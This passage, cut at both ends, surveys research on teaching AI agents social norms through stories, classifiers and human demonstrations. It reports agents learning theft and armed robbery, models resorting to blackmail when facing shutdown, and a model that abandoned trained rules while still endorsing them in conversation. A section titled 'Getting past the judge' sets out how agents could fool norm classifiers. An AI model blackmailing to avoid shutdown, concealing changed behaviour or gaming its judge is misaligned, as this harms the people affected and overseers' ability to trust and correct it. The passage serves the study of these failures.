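When examinations failed, participants clearly preferred the human-derived agent, which kept trying to get a prescription before doing anything else. Quixote went to the bank between its two attempts because this was more efficient. Harrison and colleagues suggest that people find it more natural to finish one task before starting another, and that a general preference for doing so could improve the system.

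The plot graph allowed this route because it contained only constraints on order. Someone needs money before buying medicine, but can visit the bank before or after the second examination. The storytellers' constraints can rule out impossible and improper orders and still permit many that nobody would choose. Quixote picks the one with the most reward, so the gap between the expected plan and the reward-optimal plan reappears among the acceptable stories. The gap does no harm here, and stopping at the bank on the way to the doctor could even count as a better method. The people judging the replays were asked only which agent seemed more human, not which had run the errand well.

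### Why the stealing came back

Story collections will rarely match a new environment perfectly. To test the effect of a mismatch, Harrison and colleagues removed one event at a time from the pharmacy tree and retrained the agent each time. Most removals did no damage, but the agent learned to steal when the missing event was withdrawing money, buying the strong drug or buying the weak drug.

For example, suppose every story about the library errand includes entering, finding the book, registering the loan and leaving, and each of these events earns a reward of 10. Queueing isn't one of these events, so it reduces the reward by 1.

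| Events in the tree | Return on the expected route | Return on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Enter, find, register, leave | 10 + 10 − 1 + 10 + 10 = 39 | 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 |
| Enter, find, leave | 10 + 10 − 1 − 1 + 10 = 28 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

When the tree includes all four events, it gives the robot a much stronger incentive to register the loan than a single bonus at the desk would. A robot that leaves before registering the loan loses the rewards for both registering and leaving, because leaving counts only after registration. In a longer story, it would also lose the reward for every later event.

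When registration is missing, the tree leads directly from finding the book to leaving with it. Queueing and registering then earn no reward, so the robot skips them, as it did when only delivery was rewarded.

The pharmacy works the same way. The agent must ask for the drug before buying it but can steal it without asking. If the purchase earns no reward, stealing the drug saves a step.

This explains why the missing events in Robbery World did so little damage at 0.7. Sally had to take the money out of the register before she could give it to John, so the reward for a later event led the agent to include that step. Paying for medicine isn't physically necessary, so Q-learning doesn't restore that step. Stories help most with steps that only a norm requires, and leaving those steps out of the stories also does the most harm.

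An event that matches too many actions can have the same effect. When Harrison and colleagues matched events to actions automatically, "Buy strong drugs" matched both "Purchase strong drugs" and "Pick up strong drugs". Picking up the drugs without asking for them first is stealing, but because of this match it advanced the story. Other double matches were harmless. For instance, "Go to pharmacy" matched both going inside and going outside, but the agent could never do both from the same place.

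They suggest giving a larger reward to the action that matches better. If buying takes one more step than stealing, the agent will buy only when

base reward × (similarity of buying − similarity of stealing) > 1

ignoring discounting and differences in importance. With a base reward of 10, the two similarities must differ by more than 0.1. With the base reward of 2 from Robbery World, they must differ by more than 0.5. But if both actions have passed a threshold of 0.6 and no similarity can exceed 1, the difference is at most 0.4, so the agent would steal however well "purchase" matched.

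Word similarity is also the wrong measure, since it reflects how people use "buy" and "pick up" and has no direct connection with whether anyone paid. Harrison and colleagues conclude that designers must tune the rewards precisely wherever an event has a socially unacceptable alternative. Designers would then need to know which events these are, which is much of the knowledge the stories were supposed to supply.

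### Does Quixote learn values?

In WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, Riedl says that stories implicitly contain their writers' values and that AI could reverse-engineer these values, so that a society's morals would be part of an AI from the start. In an interview for Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), he argues that people tend to describe what should happen even in very simple stories, where characters stand in line, are polite and don't steal.

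In Robbery World, following the stories made the agent's behavior more conventional but worse, though the conventional route is plausibly the better one for a trip to the pharmacy. The stories taught the agent, John, to threaten a bank teller with a gun. Without stories, and with a reward for getting away with the money, he had robbed the bank unarmed and without speaking to anyone. Both plans are theft, but the plan learned without stories is less likely to terrify or injure somebody.

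Harrison and Riedl were trying to create believable game characters, so by their own standard this was a success. It also shows that the method extracts whatever usually happens in the stories and puts it in the plot graph, whether it is good manners or armed robbery. According to Georgia Tech's press release *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Quixote earns rewards for acting like the protagonist, who in these stories is a bank robber. The events that Li and Riedl's software learned for a bank robbery include John covering his face, Sally screaming, and John waiting in line.

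A human reader might also draw a moral from the ending, in which the police catch John and a court convicts him. Quixote can't, because it treats John's arrest as only the next event in the story. If the arrest matches an action the agent can take, the agent earns a reward for taking it, just as it does for getting the money.

Nobody would use robbery stories to teach good behavior, but that means the moral judgment comes from whoever chooses the stories. Riedl seems to accept this. Science Friday reports that when the interviewer suggested he was putting his own values into the robot, he answered that the values belong to whomever "we choose to tell the stories". The World Economic Forum's *Worried about killer robots?* (2016) notes that a robot able to learn good behavior from stories could also learn bad behavior from them.

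The reward is another reason for doubt. In Pharmacy World, any action that doesn't advance the story brings a penalty of 1, so stealing a drug is penalized no more than taking one step along the street. The agent avoids theft only because paying for the drug earns more reward.

According to the forum post *Link: Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl said that Quixote has not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after learning from the stories. The difference matters in new situations. A person who has learned not to steal medicine would usually see that the same rule applies to library books, but Quixote would need a new set of stories, a new tree and more training before it had any reason to borrow a book properly.

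The results of removing events support the same conclusion. If the reward had contained anything like a value against stealing, deleting one purchase from the tree should not have been enough to make theft the best plan. This is evidence about the reward, not the trained agent, because the researchers trained a new agent after each change. They did not test whether an agent that had already learned to pay would keep paying in a different shop.

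A critic could object that none of this matters to a customer whose robot always pays. Reliable habits would be enough for a robot that runs one kind of errand in a familiar setting, and asking whether it has values would not be a fair test of its worth.

 

Riedl recommends the technique for robots that have a limited purpose and need to deal with people to achieve it. Georgia Tech's release calls it a "primitive first step" toward general moral reasoning, which is a reasonable description of the results. The stronger claim that the system recovers a society's morals from its stories goes well beyond those results.

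### Writing the norms down

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, criticize a related idea, using inverse reinforcement learning to guarantee ethical AI. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that best explains examples of behavior. They argue that people and AI systems can't coordinate or reason about morality together unless the system can also represent norms explicitly, and they propose a hybrid design that does so.

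Their argument is about inverse reinforcement learning, which Harrison and Riedl distinguish from Quixote. Inverse reinforcement learning treats examples as evidence of one underlying reward, while Quixote uses them to define a range of acceptable behavior. The objection also applies to Quixote, because both methods leave the agent with numbers. A reward of 10 for paying doesn't show whether payment is a duty, a habit or a physical necessity, and an agent that has only this number can't give a reason for paying.

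An explicit norm against taking anything from the pharmacy without buying it would have prevented the failures in Pharmacy World. Asking and paying would then be the only way to get the drug, so deleting the reward for the purchase would make no difference. The agent would pay for the same reason that Sally opens the cash register. The designer would no longer have to tune the rewards so that paying scores one point more than stealing.

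Somebody still has to write the norm, though, and the software has to detect when an action breaks it. A program that can't distinguish "Pick up strong drugs" from "Purchase strong drugs" would have the same trouble applying a ban on theft. Riedl also argues for stories on the grounds that nobody can write down every value that matters in a complex setting. Stories seem to be an easy way to collect the many ordinary steps that nobody would think to list, but a short list of prohibitions seems much safer for protecting the few steps that an agent would benefit from skipping.

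### Stories or demonstrations

An agent can also learn from people who show it what to do, but Harrison and Riedl give several reasons to prefer stories. A demonstrator usually has to make a complete run through the agent's environment, and so must know how it works. Some demonstrations require physical actions that elderly or disabled people may find difficult. Other training methods require people to supply examples of failure or to give feedback on situations they have never encountered. Almost anyone can tell a story, and Riedl says nobody has to learn how to teach a computer first.

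Stories can also include things that demonstrations can't easily show, such as a character's thoughts and hypothetical situations, including ones that would be dangerous or illegal to act out. They aren't tied to one building or robot, so a story about borrowing a book could apply to many libraries.

The drawback is that storytellers leave things out. Riedl acknowledges that they rely on knowledge they share with their readers, skip events that don't affect the plot, and include actions that an agent can't perform. Someone describing a trip to the pharmacy can forget to mention paying, but someone acting it out has to pay or visibly fail to. If enough people forget, the payment may never become an event in the script, and the experiments with missing events suggest what would happen then.

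None of these experiments directly compared stories with demonstrations. Pharmacy World can't show that stories are easier to provide, because the researchers wrote its stories with full knowledge of the environment. Its nearest equivalent to a direct comparison favors demonstrations. The human-derived agent, based on just three people playing the game, seemed more humanlike than Quixote in 42 comparisons and less humanlike in 14. But the researchers wrote that agent by hand, so it doesn't show how well an algorithm would have learned from the same players.

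Robbery World used stories written by outsiders, but much work remained once the stories were written. The agent behaved sensibly when the researchers matched events to actions by hand or happened to choose a threshold of 0.7. With a slightly higher threshold the police disappeared, and a slightly lower one caused the repeated gun-showing. Someone had to look at the resulting robberies to find out which threshold was right.

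Each new activity also needs its own collection of stories, because every topic requires a separate plot graph. Riedl's slides *Automated Story Generation as a Lens for Fundamental Artificial Intelligence* list this among the limits of learning scripts from crowdsourced stories. Later systems, such as the one in *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023), try to work from a single example story.

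## Can one story or a learned sense of norms do the same?

In 2023, Peng and colleagues tried to get an effect like Quixote's from a single story, using a method called Story Shaping. It treats the story as a set of facts for the agent to make true and, by design, ignores the order of events.

Software first breaks the story into facts. "I drink coffee in the kitchen", for example, becomes (you, drink, coffee) and (you, in, kitchen). The facts form a graph, with people and things as points and the relations between them as lines. As the agent plays, another program builds a graph of the agent's own world by answering questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?" The agent's reward at each step is

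r′ = r + α · (story match) + β · (exploration)

where r is the ordinary reward from the game. The story match is a fixed amount for each new fact in the agent's graph that also appears in the story's graph. The exploration term rewards facts that the agent has never recorded before, and α and β set the weight of the two extra terms.

Suppose somebody tells the library robot, "I found the book, registered the loan and took the book home", and the robot gets a reward of 3 for each fact that matches this story. Registering takes two extra steps and earns 3, so the robot does it. Registering again earns nothing, because the fact is already in the robot's graph. But the 3 is never subtracted later, so the shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't apply and the best plan can change.

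However, a single story doesn't show which steps are essential and which are whims. If the storyteller also mentions reading a magazine, that step gets a reward of 3 as well, whereas Quixote could give less weight to a step that few people mentioned. If the storyteller forgets to mention the loan, registering it gets no reward. Ignoring the order of steps is also a problem, as it was with action distance, because a car would get the same reward for changing lanes before signaling as after.

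### Breakfast before work

Peng and colleagues tested the method in text games, where the player reads short descriptions and types commands. In 9:05, a man wakes up to a phone call telling him to go to work. He can leave at once, and eating breakfast and showering don't affect whether the player wins. In the example story, he eats a Pop-Tart and showers before going to work. The table shows averages over 20 test runs.

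| Game | Steps with the story | Steps without | Wins, both agents | "Common sense" score with the story | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | 16.30 | 7.25 | 100% | 3.90 of 4 | 0.40 |
| Shopping for clothes | 12.35 | 6.30 | 100% | 3.70 of 4 | 0.90 |
| Getting medicine | 19.15 | 14.30 | 95% | 6.70 of 8 | 0.70 |

The common-sense scores are weak evidence of common sense. In 9:05, the agent gets 2 points for the shower and 2 for the Pop-Tart, both of which the story told it to do, so the score shows only that the training worked. The medicine game also gives as many points for a shower as for a prescription.

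As a more independent check, thirty people compared transcripts of the two agents. For 9:05, 64% thought the agent with the story showed more common sense, and 9% chose the other agent. But only 36% found its actions easier to understand, against 45% for the agent that went straight to work. These percentages come from only 11 judgments. The difference in common sense was statistically significant in 9:05 and the shopping game but not in the medicine game, and the difference in understanding was not significant in any game. Some readers said that shorter transcripts were easier to follow, which makes sense because the goal of going to work explains leaving the house but not having a Pop-Tart first.

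Peng and colleagues also had ChatGPT write the stories from a description of the opening scene and the goal. Its stories mentioned coffee in 9:05 and store directories in the shopping game, although the games don't contain them. These objects did no harm because they could never match anything in the agent's world. The agent got no reward for them and learned from the rest of the stories. It finished every game, and readers again preferred it on common sense, by 71% to 14% in 9:05 and 63% to 25% in the shopping game. In one example, it tried the clothes on before paying, while the agent without a story paid immediately.

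A missing step is harder to notice than a missing object, and ChatGPT's stories varied a lot. Of three it wrote for 9:05, only one included a shower and none included any food. So an agent that learns from one story depends heavily on which one it gets.

Like Quixote, the method copies bad examples as readily as good ones. In a fantasy game, Peng and colleagues trained agents on stories about a thief, an adventurer, a thug and a bum. Readers matched each character to the right agent 58% to 73% of the time. They most easily recognized the thug, who kills a watchmaker in his story.

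### Learning manners from a comic

Another approach is to learn a general sense of acceptable behavior once and apply it to any task. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) took its examples from *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. The character in each example shows whether the behavior is acceptable, so nobody has to sort the examples. A text classifier trained on the comic was up to 90% accurate on it, and 83% and 85% accurate on two other collections of text without further training.

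Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used this classifier to steer agents. It reads a description of an action and produces two scores, L₊ for normal behavior and L₋ for behavior that breaks norms. One agent multiplied its task reward by the difference:

reward = task reward × (L₊ − L₋)

A similar agent multiplied the reward by L₊ alone. A third agent used policy shaping, which left the reward unchanged and multiplied the agent's raw preference for each action by (L₊ − L₋) before it chose. As printed, that formula gives the wrong result when a raw preference is negative, because a higher score then makes the product lower.

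In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery. It can do this quickly by beating an informant and shooting the robber, or take a longer, peaceful route by doing the informant a favor and persuading the robber to surrender. An agent without the classifier learned the quick route. The two agents with adjusted rewards almost always took the peaceful route and still earned the full task reward. The policy-shaping agent favored the peaceful route less consistently.

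In Clerk World, a small post office, the agent earns reward for stamping forms, and each time it helps somebody it loses the chance to earn reward for one form. The two agents with adjusted rewards hardly ever helped. One reason may be that their formulas multiply the task reward by a score, so helping, which earns no task reward, still earns zero. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of them did learn to help in an easier world where helping didn't mean giving up reward.

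The policy-shaping agent helped much more often but earned only about 40% of the best task score. Helping doesn't explain all of the shortfall, because the score fell late in training without any rise in helpful actions. The score also counts only stamped forms, so a customer at the counter might rate the agent's work more highly.

The classifier's judgments were unreliable. To avoid choosing the wording themselves, Al Nahian and colleagues had online workers describe each action and kept three descriptions per action. The table shows some average scores.

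| Action | Normal | Breaks norms |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Ask the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

Shooting the robbers did slightly better than asking them to surrender, and walking south did worse than both. Some workers had written loaded descriptions of neutral actions, which may explain the last row. In a further test, Al Nahian and colleagues changed only the descriptions. An agent in Superhero World strongly preferred the peaceful actions with two of the three sets of descriptions, but mixed peaceful and violent actions with the other.

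### Removing bad actions from the menu

In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) applied norms before reinforcement learning began. They used 25 text adventure games in which earlier researchers had labeled harmful and helpful actions. In one, *Zork*, an agent can score points while breaking into a house.

The agent GALAD uses a small language model, trained on transcripts of other games, to propose actions in each situation. A much larger model called Delphi, trained on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, estimated how likely each action in the transcripts was to be bad. Training then multiplied each example's weight by 1 − P(bad), so an action with a 90% chance of being bad kept only a tenth of its weight. During reinforcement learning, GALAD could choose only from the actions the small model proposed.

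For the library robot, this weighting would work rather like the locked gate, but it would only make bad proposals rarer. If the robot tries one and earns more reward, training will still favor that proposal.

| Agent | Harm score | Share of the game's points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Similar agent with no norms | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| Best earlier agent with norms | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
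| GALAD with a penalty for bad actions in its reward | 1.53 | 2.45% |
| GALAD guided by the games' own labels | 0.45 | 3.52% |

Ammanabrolu and colleagues report 25% less harmful behavior, relative to progress in the game, than the best earlier agent. Without adjusting for progress, harm fell by 15%. All of these agents earned less than 4% of the available points, so the results mostly concern the early parts of long games.

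Adding a penalty to the reward made the agent worse at the games and didn't improve its behavior. This is some evidence for filtering actions first, at least with a judge this noisy. The last row suggests that the judge was the main problem. With accurate labels, harm fell by almost two-thirds and the agent earned only slightly fewer points, so most of the remaining harm wasn't necessary for success.

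### The MACHIAVELLI benchmark

In 2023, Pan and other researchers released MACHIAVELLI, a much larger set of 134 text games with about 572,000 scenes. Its labels cover violations such as deception, stealing and killing, as well as gaining power and harming other characters. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues later reran several of the MACHIAVELLI agents on ten of the games and added their own method.

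The original benchmark included an agent with an "artificial conscience". Whenever a classifier's harm score for an action exceeds a threshold, the agent subtracts a penalty from its estimate of that action's value. Mujtaba and colleagues left the trained agent alone and stepped in only when it was choosing an action:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

Here α runs from 0, where the agent decides alone, to 1, where the classifier does.

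| Agent | Points | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for reward only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
| Trained for reward, steered with α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Trained for reward, steered with α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |

Training for reward more than doubled the points and raised violations by 62%. The artificial conscience kept 93% of those points and removed about nine-tenths of the extra violations. Steering with α = 0.5 reduced violations slightly further but lost almost half the points. On these totals, the conscience looks like the better trade-off, though steering needs no retraining and can target one kind of violation at a time.

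Suppose the library robot's training gives a 90% probability to walking out and 10% to queueing, and the classifier reverses those probabilities. With α = 0.5, steering averages the two, so the robot walks out half the time and queues the other half. The drawback is that the robot chooses at random between a quick plan and a polite one, instead of finding a plan that is both.

Mujtaba and colleagues also found that agents with lower rates of killing and physical harm tended to deceive and spy more. They suggest that the alternative to violence in these games is often a milder violation. Reversing the steering undid much of the artificial conscience's training, so whoever controls the classifier can use it to make an agent behave worse.

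### Stories as training text for language models

All of these agents used models that are small by current standards. Developers of large language models have since tried training them on text about AI systems that behave well. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added such documents to the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, at about 1% of the total. The model then chose the misaligned option on 9% of questions, down from 45%. Each question described a scene and offered two options, so the experiment measured answers rather than what an agent would do over many steps.

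*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how models act. In one scenario, an AI agent with access to a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Some models resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think the models treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what they had learned about AI characters, probably from science fiction.

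The researchers therefore trained models on different fiction. In one experiment, they generated about 12,000 stories about AI systems that behave well, many of them about difficult conversations with users. The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions. They combined stories like these with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its models should behave. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

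This is the strongest evidence here that stories can change what an agent does, since the agent acts through tools rather than just picking an answer. But the test covers only one flagrant act, so an agent could pass it and still skip every identity check on its list. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behavior. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

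Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied what happens when later training pushes against what a model learned earlier. Their models, which chose crews for trading ships in a fictional world, first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when another crew is cheaper. They then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the charter was also the most profitable choice. In new cases where the charter and profit conflicted, one model followed the charter 90% of the time.

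The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the right answer was to break the charter for profit. The same model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. But in conversation it endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a different model, the charter documents raised rule-following by 34 percentage points after training on examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Versions that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter but still chose profit.

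Baines and colleagues measured single choices rather than long plans, and they warn that AI companies may use better methods. Their results don't contradict those of Kutasov and colleagues, whose later training was consistent with the documents. Together, the two papers suggest that good stories help most when the reward favors the same behavior or is neutral, which isn't the case when the library robot is rewarded for skipping the desk.

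### Whose norms?

The *Goofus & Gallant* classifier reflects what one Western society expected of children when the comic appeared. *Learning Norms from Stories* suggests training on similar material from other cultures, but Al Nahian and colleagues acknowledge that such material is scarce. They add that behavior that was once normal may no longer be. Ammanabrolu and colleagues also say that their games, labels and training data lean heavily toward Western norms.

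People within one group disagree too. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed 210 game scenes to trained online workers, who agreed with the existing labels about whether an action was good or bad only 67% of the time. Pairs of workers agreed with each other 83% of the time, but after correcting for chance, their agreement was just 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on such judgments gives a single answer even when people disagree.

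With language models, the characters in the stories matter as well. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people helping each other. In 100 of them, the helper gives subtly harmful advice after an insult. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In further experiments, models picked up more from characters who resembled an AI assistant, for example by being helpful, and from characters with ties to elite universities. In one case, the model adopted those characters' moral beliefs. A developer who carefully collects stories from many communities could therefore still end up with a model that mostly follows one community.

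General norms also don't settle local questions, such as whether readers at a particular library should reshelve their books. A new employee would learn this by watching other people. *NormGym* (2026) tested whether language-model agents can learn a community's unfamiliar norms the same way, and found that they learned only from their own violations, not from seeing others follow or break the rules. Training them to predict which actions are allowed, for themselves and for others, helped somewhat.

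### Getting past the judge

Al Nahian, Ammanabrolu, Mujtaba and their colleagues didn't test whether agents learn to fool the classifiers that guide them, but their designs suggest several ways it could happen.

The simplest case is omission. A classifier that judges actions one at a time can miss a skipped loan because there is no action to judge, and observers who mark each action as expected or not can miss it for the same reason. To notice it, the classifier would need a record of the whole errand and some idea of what the errand should include. Norm classifiers are therefore much better suited to catching bad actions than to noticing missing ones.

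An agent could also benefit from the classifier's mistakes. The classifiers that Mujtaba and colleagues trained caught 89.6% of violations on average. If a robot has ten harmful shortcuts and the classifier has that chance of catching each one independently, the probability that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.896¹⁰, or about 67%. Training would then favor the shortcut that the classifier missed. A threshold like the one in the artificial conscience has a similar weakness, because an action that scores just below it carries no penalty.

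An agent could also get a bad action past the judge by describing it favorably. The agents in Superhero World couldn't choose how workers described their actions, but changing the description changed what one of the agents learned. A language-model agent often writes its own account of its actions. If the judge reads that account, "took the book home for the user" will probably score better than "left without registering the loan", and training on the judge's score would reward the agent for choosing the first description.

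Mujtaba and colleagues steer the agent only after training, which removes much of this pressure because the agent never earns reward for getting past the classifier. The classifier's existing mistakes remain, however, and a language model that has learned elsewhere to work out what a grader checks might do the same with a norm judge.

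## How far do human demonstrations hold an agent to human ways?

A recording of someone's trip to the library includes the stop at the loan desk, which a story about the trip might leave out. Designers can train an agent to copy such recordings, infer a reward from them, or train the agent for reward while penalizing it for departing from what people do.

### Copying people and inferring what they want

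Behavioral cloning is the simplest way to copy people. A neural network learns to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation, and the agent then acts on those predictions. This needs no reward, and nothing in the training favors a shortcut that people don't take.

Small errors in imitation add up. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, cloned 30 minutes of recorded driving, and the clone's predictions matched 97% to 99% of the recorded actions. If a driver has an independent 98% chance of picking the human action at each of the 80 steps in a trip, the chance of matching people throughout is 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20%. Most errors are harmless, but some take the car into positions that no recording covers, where its next prediction is worse. On roads it had not seen, among cars that replayed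 recorded human trips, the clone reached its destination only 44% of the time.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the recordings, commonly assumes that people choose a route with probability proportional to exp(return), so they are more likely to take better routes but sometimes take worse ones. Under this assumption, if 99 of 100 visitors register their loans, the expected route must be worth ln 99, or about 4.6, more to them than the shortcut. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that cloning typically captures only errors in predicting actions, while the inferred reward also accounts for where the actions lead.

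The figure of 4.6 depends on an assumption about how reliably people choose. If their choices are twice as noisy, the same recordings imply a difference of 9.2. The recordings also don't show why people registered. In a library with a locked exit gate, every visitor registers, so a reward of 0 for registering fits the recordings as well as a reward of 10. A robot trained with a reward of 0 would have no reason to stop at the desk in a library without a gate.

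### Reward with a penalty for leaving human behavior

The third method keeps the designer's reward and adds a reference policy, often a clone of human behavior. The agent maximizes its expected reward minus a penalty for differing from the reference policy. The difference is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities.

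Treat each route through the library as a single choice a, with return r(a). The agent then maximizes

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / π_ref(a)]

where π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = β ln[π*(a)/π_ref(a)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

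β ln Z − β Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / π*(a)]

The agent can't affect the first term. The sum in the second is the divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same. The best policy is therefore π* itself, or

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same result and interprets it as a belief update that starts from the reference policy and uses the reward as evidence.

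Suppose people take the library shortcut 1% of the time, and its return is 2 higher than the expected route's, as it was with a penalty of 1 per step. The odds that the agent takes the shortcut are then (1/99) · exp(2/β).

| Penalty strength β | How often the robot takes the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 99.6% |

Lowering β only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.4, turns a robot that usually registers its loans into one that usually doesn't.

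When the two routes have equal returns, the penalty makes the robot take the shortcut as often as people do, 1% of the time, whereas a reward for delivery alone would leave the choice open. The penalty also preserves habits, such as looking over the new arrivals, because it depends only on how often people do something, not on why.

Bad habits survive too. If 30% of visitors walk out without registering, a robot with β = 1 does so 76% of the time.

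A route that people never take has a reference probability of 0, so the robot never takes it either, however high its return. But if people take a route even very rarely, a high enough return can make the robot take it often. If people take a route with probability p and the other routes have equal returns, the route needs an extra return of β ln[(1 − p)/p] to become as likely as all the others combined. This is 4.6β for p = 1% and 13.8β for p = one in a million, only three times as much.

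### Diplomacy

The clearest evidence that human data can matter comes from games that require cooperation. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. They write down their orders and reveal them simultaneously. One player's unit can support another's attack, but the two orders must match exactly, so allies need shared habits, particularly in the "no-press" version, where they can't talk.

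In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely through self-play, or playing against copies of itself. In a two-player version of the game, where there is no one to cooperate with, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

If all seven players were equally good, each would average 14.3%. A single DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, while a single SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. DORA played well by its own conventions, but even a second DORA, trained with a different random seed, did not share them. Each of the two scored between 3% and 8% when it played alone against six copies of the other.

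An agent that started from human games and kept choosing among human-like moves during training did much better, scoring 36.3% against six SearchBots. However, starting from human play is not enough to keep an agent close to it. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that this agent predicted only 37.8% of the orders people gave, compared with 29.1% for DORA.

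Jacob and colleagues penalized their Diplomacy agent for departing from human play while it planned its moves. With a fairly strong penalty, the agent predicted human orders about as well as a model trained to imitate human players, and scored 1.4 times as much. With a much weaker penalty, it predicted human orders better and scored higher than a planner with no penalty.

Experiments in chess and Go gave similar results. A chess program trained to imitate players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Adding a search that stayed close to the imitated play raised this to 54.3% and made the program much stronger. People plan ahead, so a program that also plans can resemble them more closely than one that only copies their moves.

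In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the penalty in training as well and tested the resulting agents against people. Their tournament had 62 human participants and 200 games. Each game had one agent and six people, and nobody knew which player was the agent. The table shows the agents' ranks among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

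| Agent | Use of human games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for leaving human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some simulated players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat a clone of human players | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

Each score has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points, so the gap between DORA and the Diplodocus agents is fairly convincing. The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could be chance, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

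When planning, Diplodocus modeled players as following human habits to varying degrees, but it chose its own moves with only a very weak penalty for departing from those habits. Much of the benefit of human data may therefore have come from predicting people, which constrains an agent less than imitating them does.

### Cooking with a partner

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this use of human data more directly. In its version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for a shared reward of 20. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and cloned their behavior. They then trained an agent to earn as much reward as possible with the clone as its partner. Its reward included no penalty for acting unlike a person.

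Sixty people recruited online each played with one of three kinds of agent. In three of the five kitchens, the agent trained with the clone earned more than the agents trained only with other agents. It earned about as much as the better of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant.

The failures show how an efficient plan can depend on an unusual partner. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom one, the agent waited for soup from the top. In another, the agents' plan relied on everyone circulating in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The participants learned to work around some of these habits, so the rewards understate how awkward the agents were to work with.

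Carroll and colleagues suggested that sufficiently varied training might make up for much of the missing human data. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) offers some support. In its study with 25 people in one of the same kitchens, an agent trained on diverse conventions scored above the average for someone playing with an expert human partner. The result was only just significant (p = 0.045), and none of the other three agents achieved this.

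Variety in training partners helps only if it includes the ways people differ from reward maximizers. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with a pool of partners that all sought the game's reward. Onion soup was a sensible plan for the agent to expect, but when a human partner wanted to make tomato soup, the agent added onions anyway, which produced a worthless mixture.

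### Driving

Drivers also rely on conventions, and a car trained only to reach its destination without crashing gets no reward for following most of them. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained simulated cars in self-play on 200 recorded traffic scenes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination. Some cars also received a small penalty for departing from a policy trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. The table shows how the cars did in 10,000 new scenes, where the other cars replayed human trips.

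| Policy | Reached destination | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
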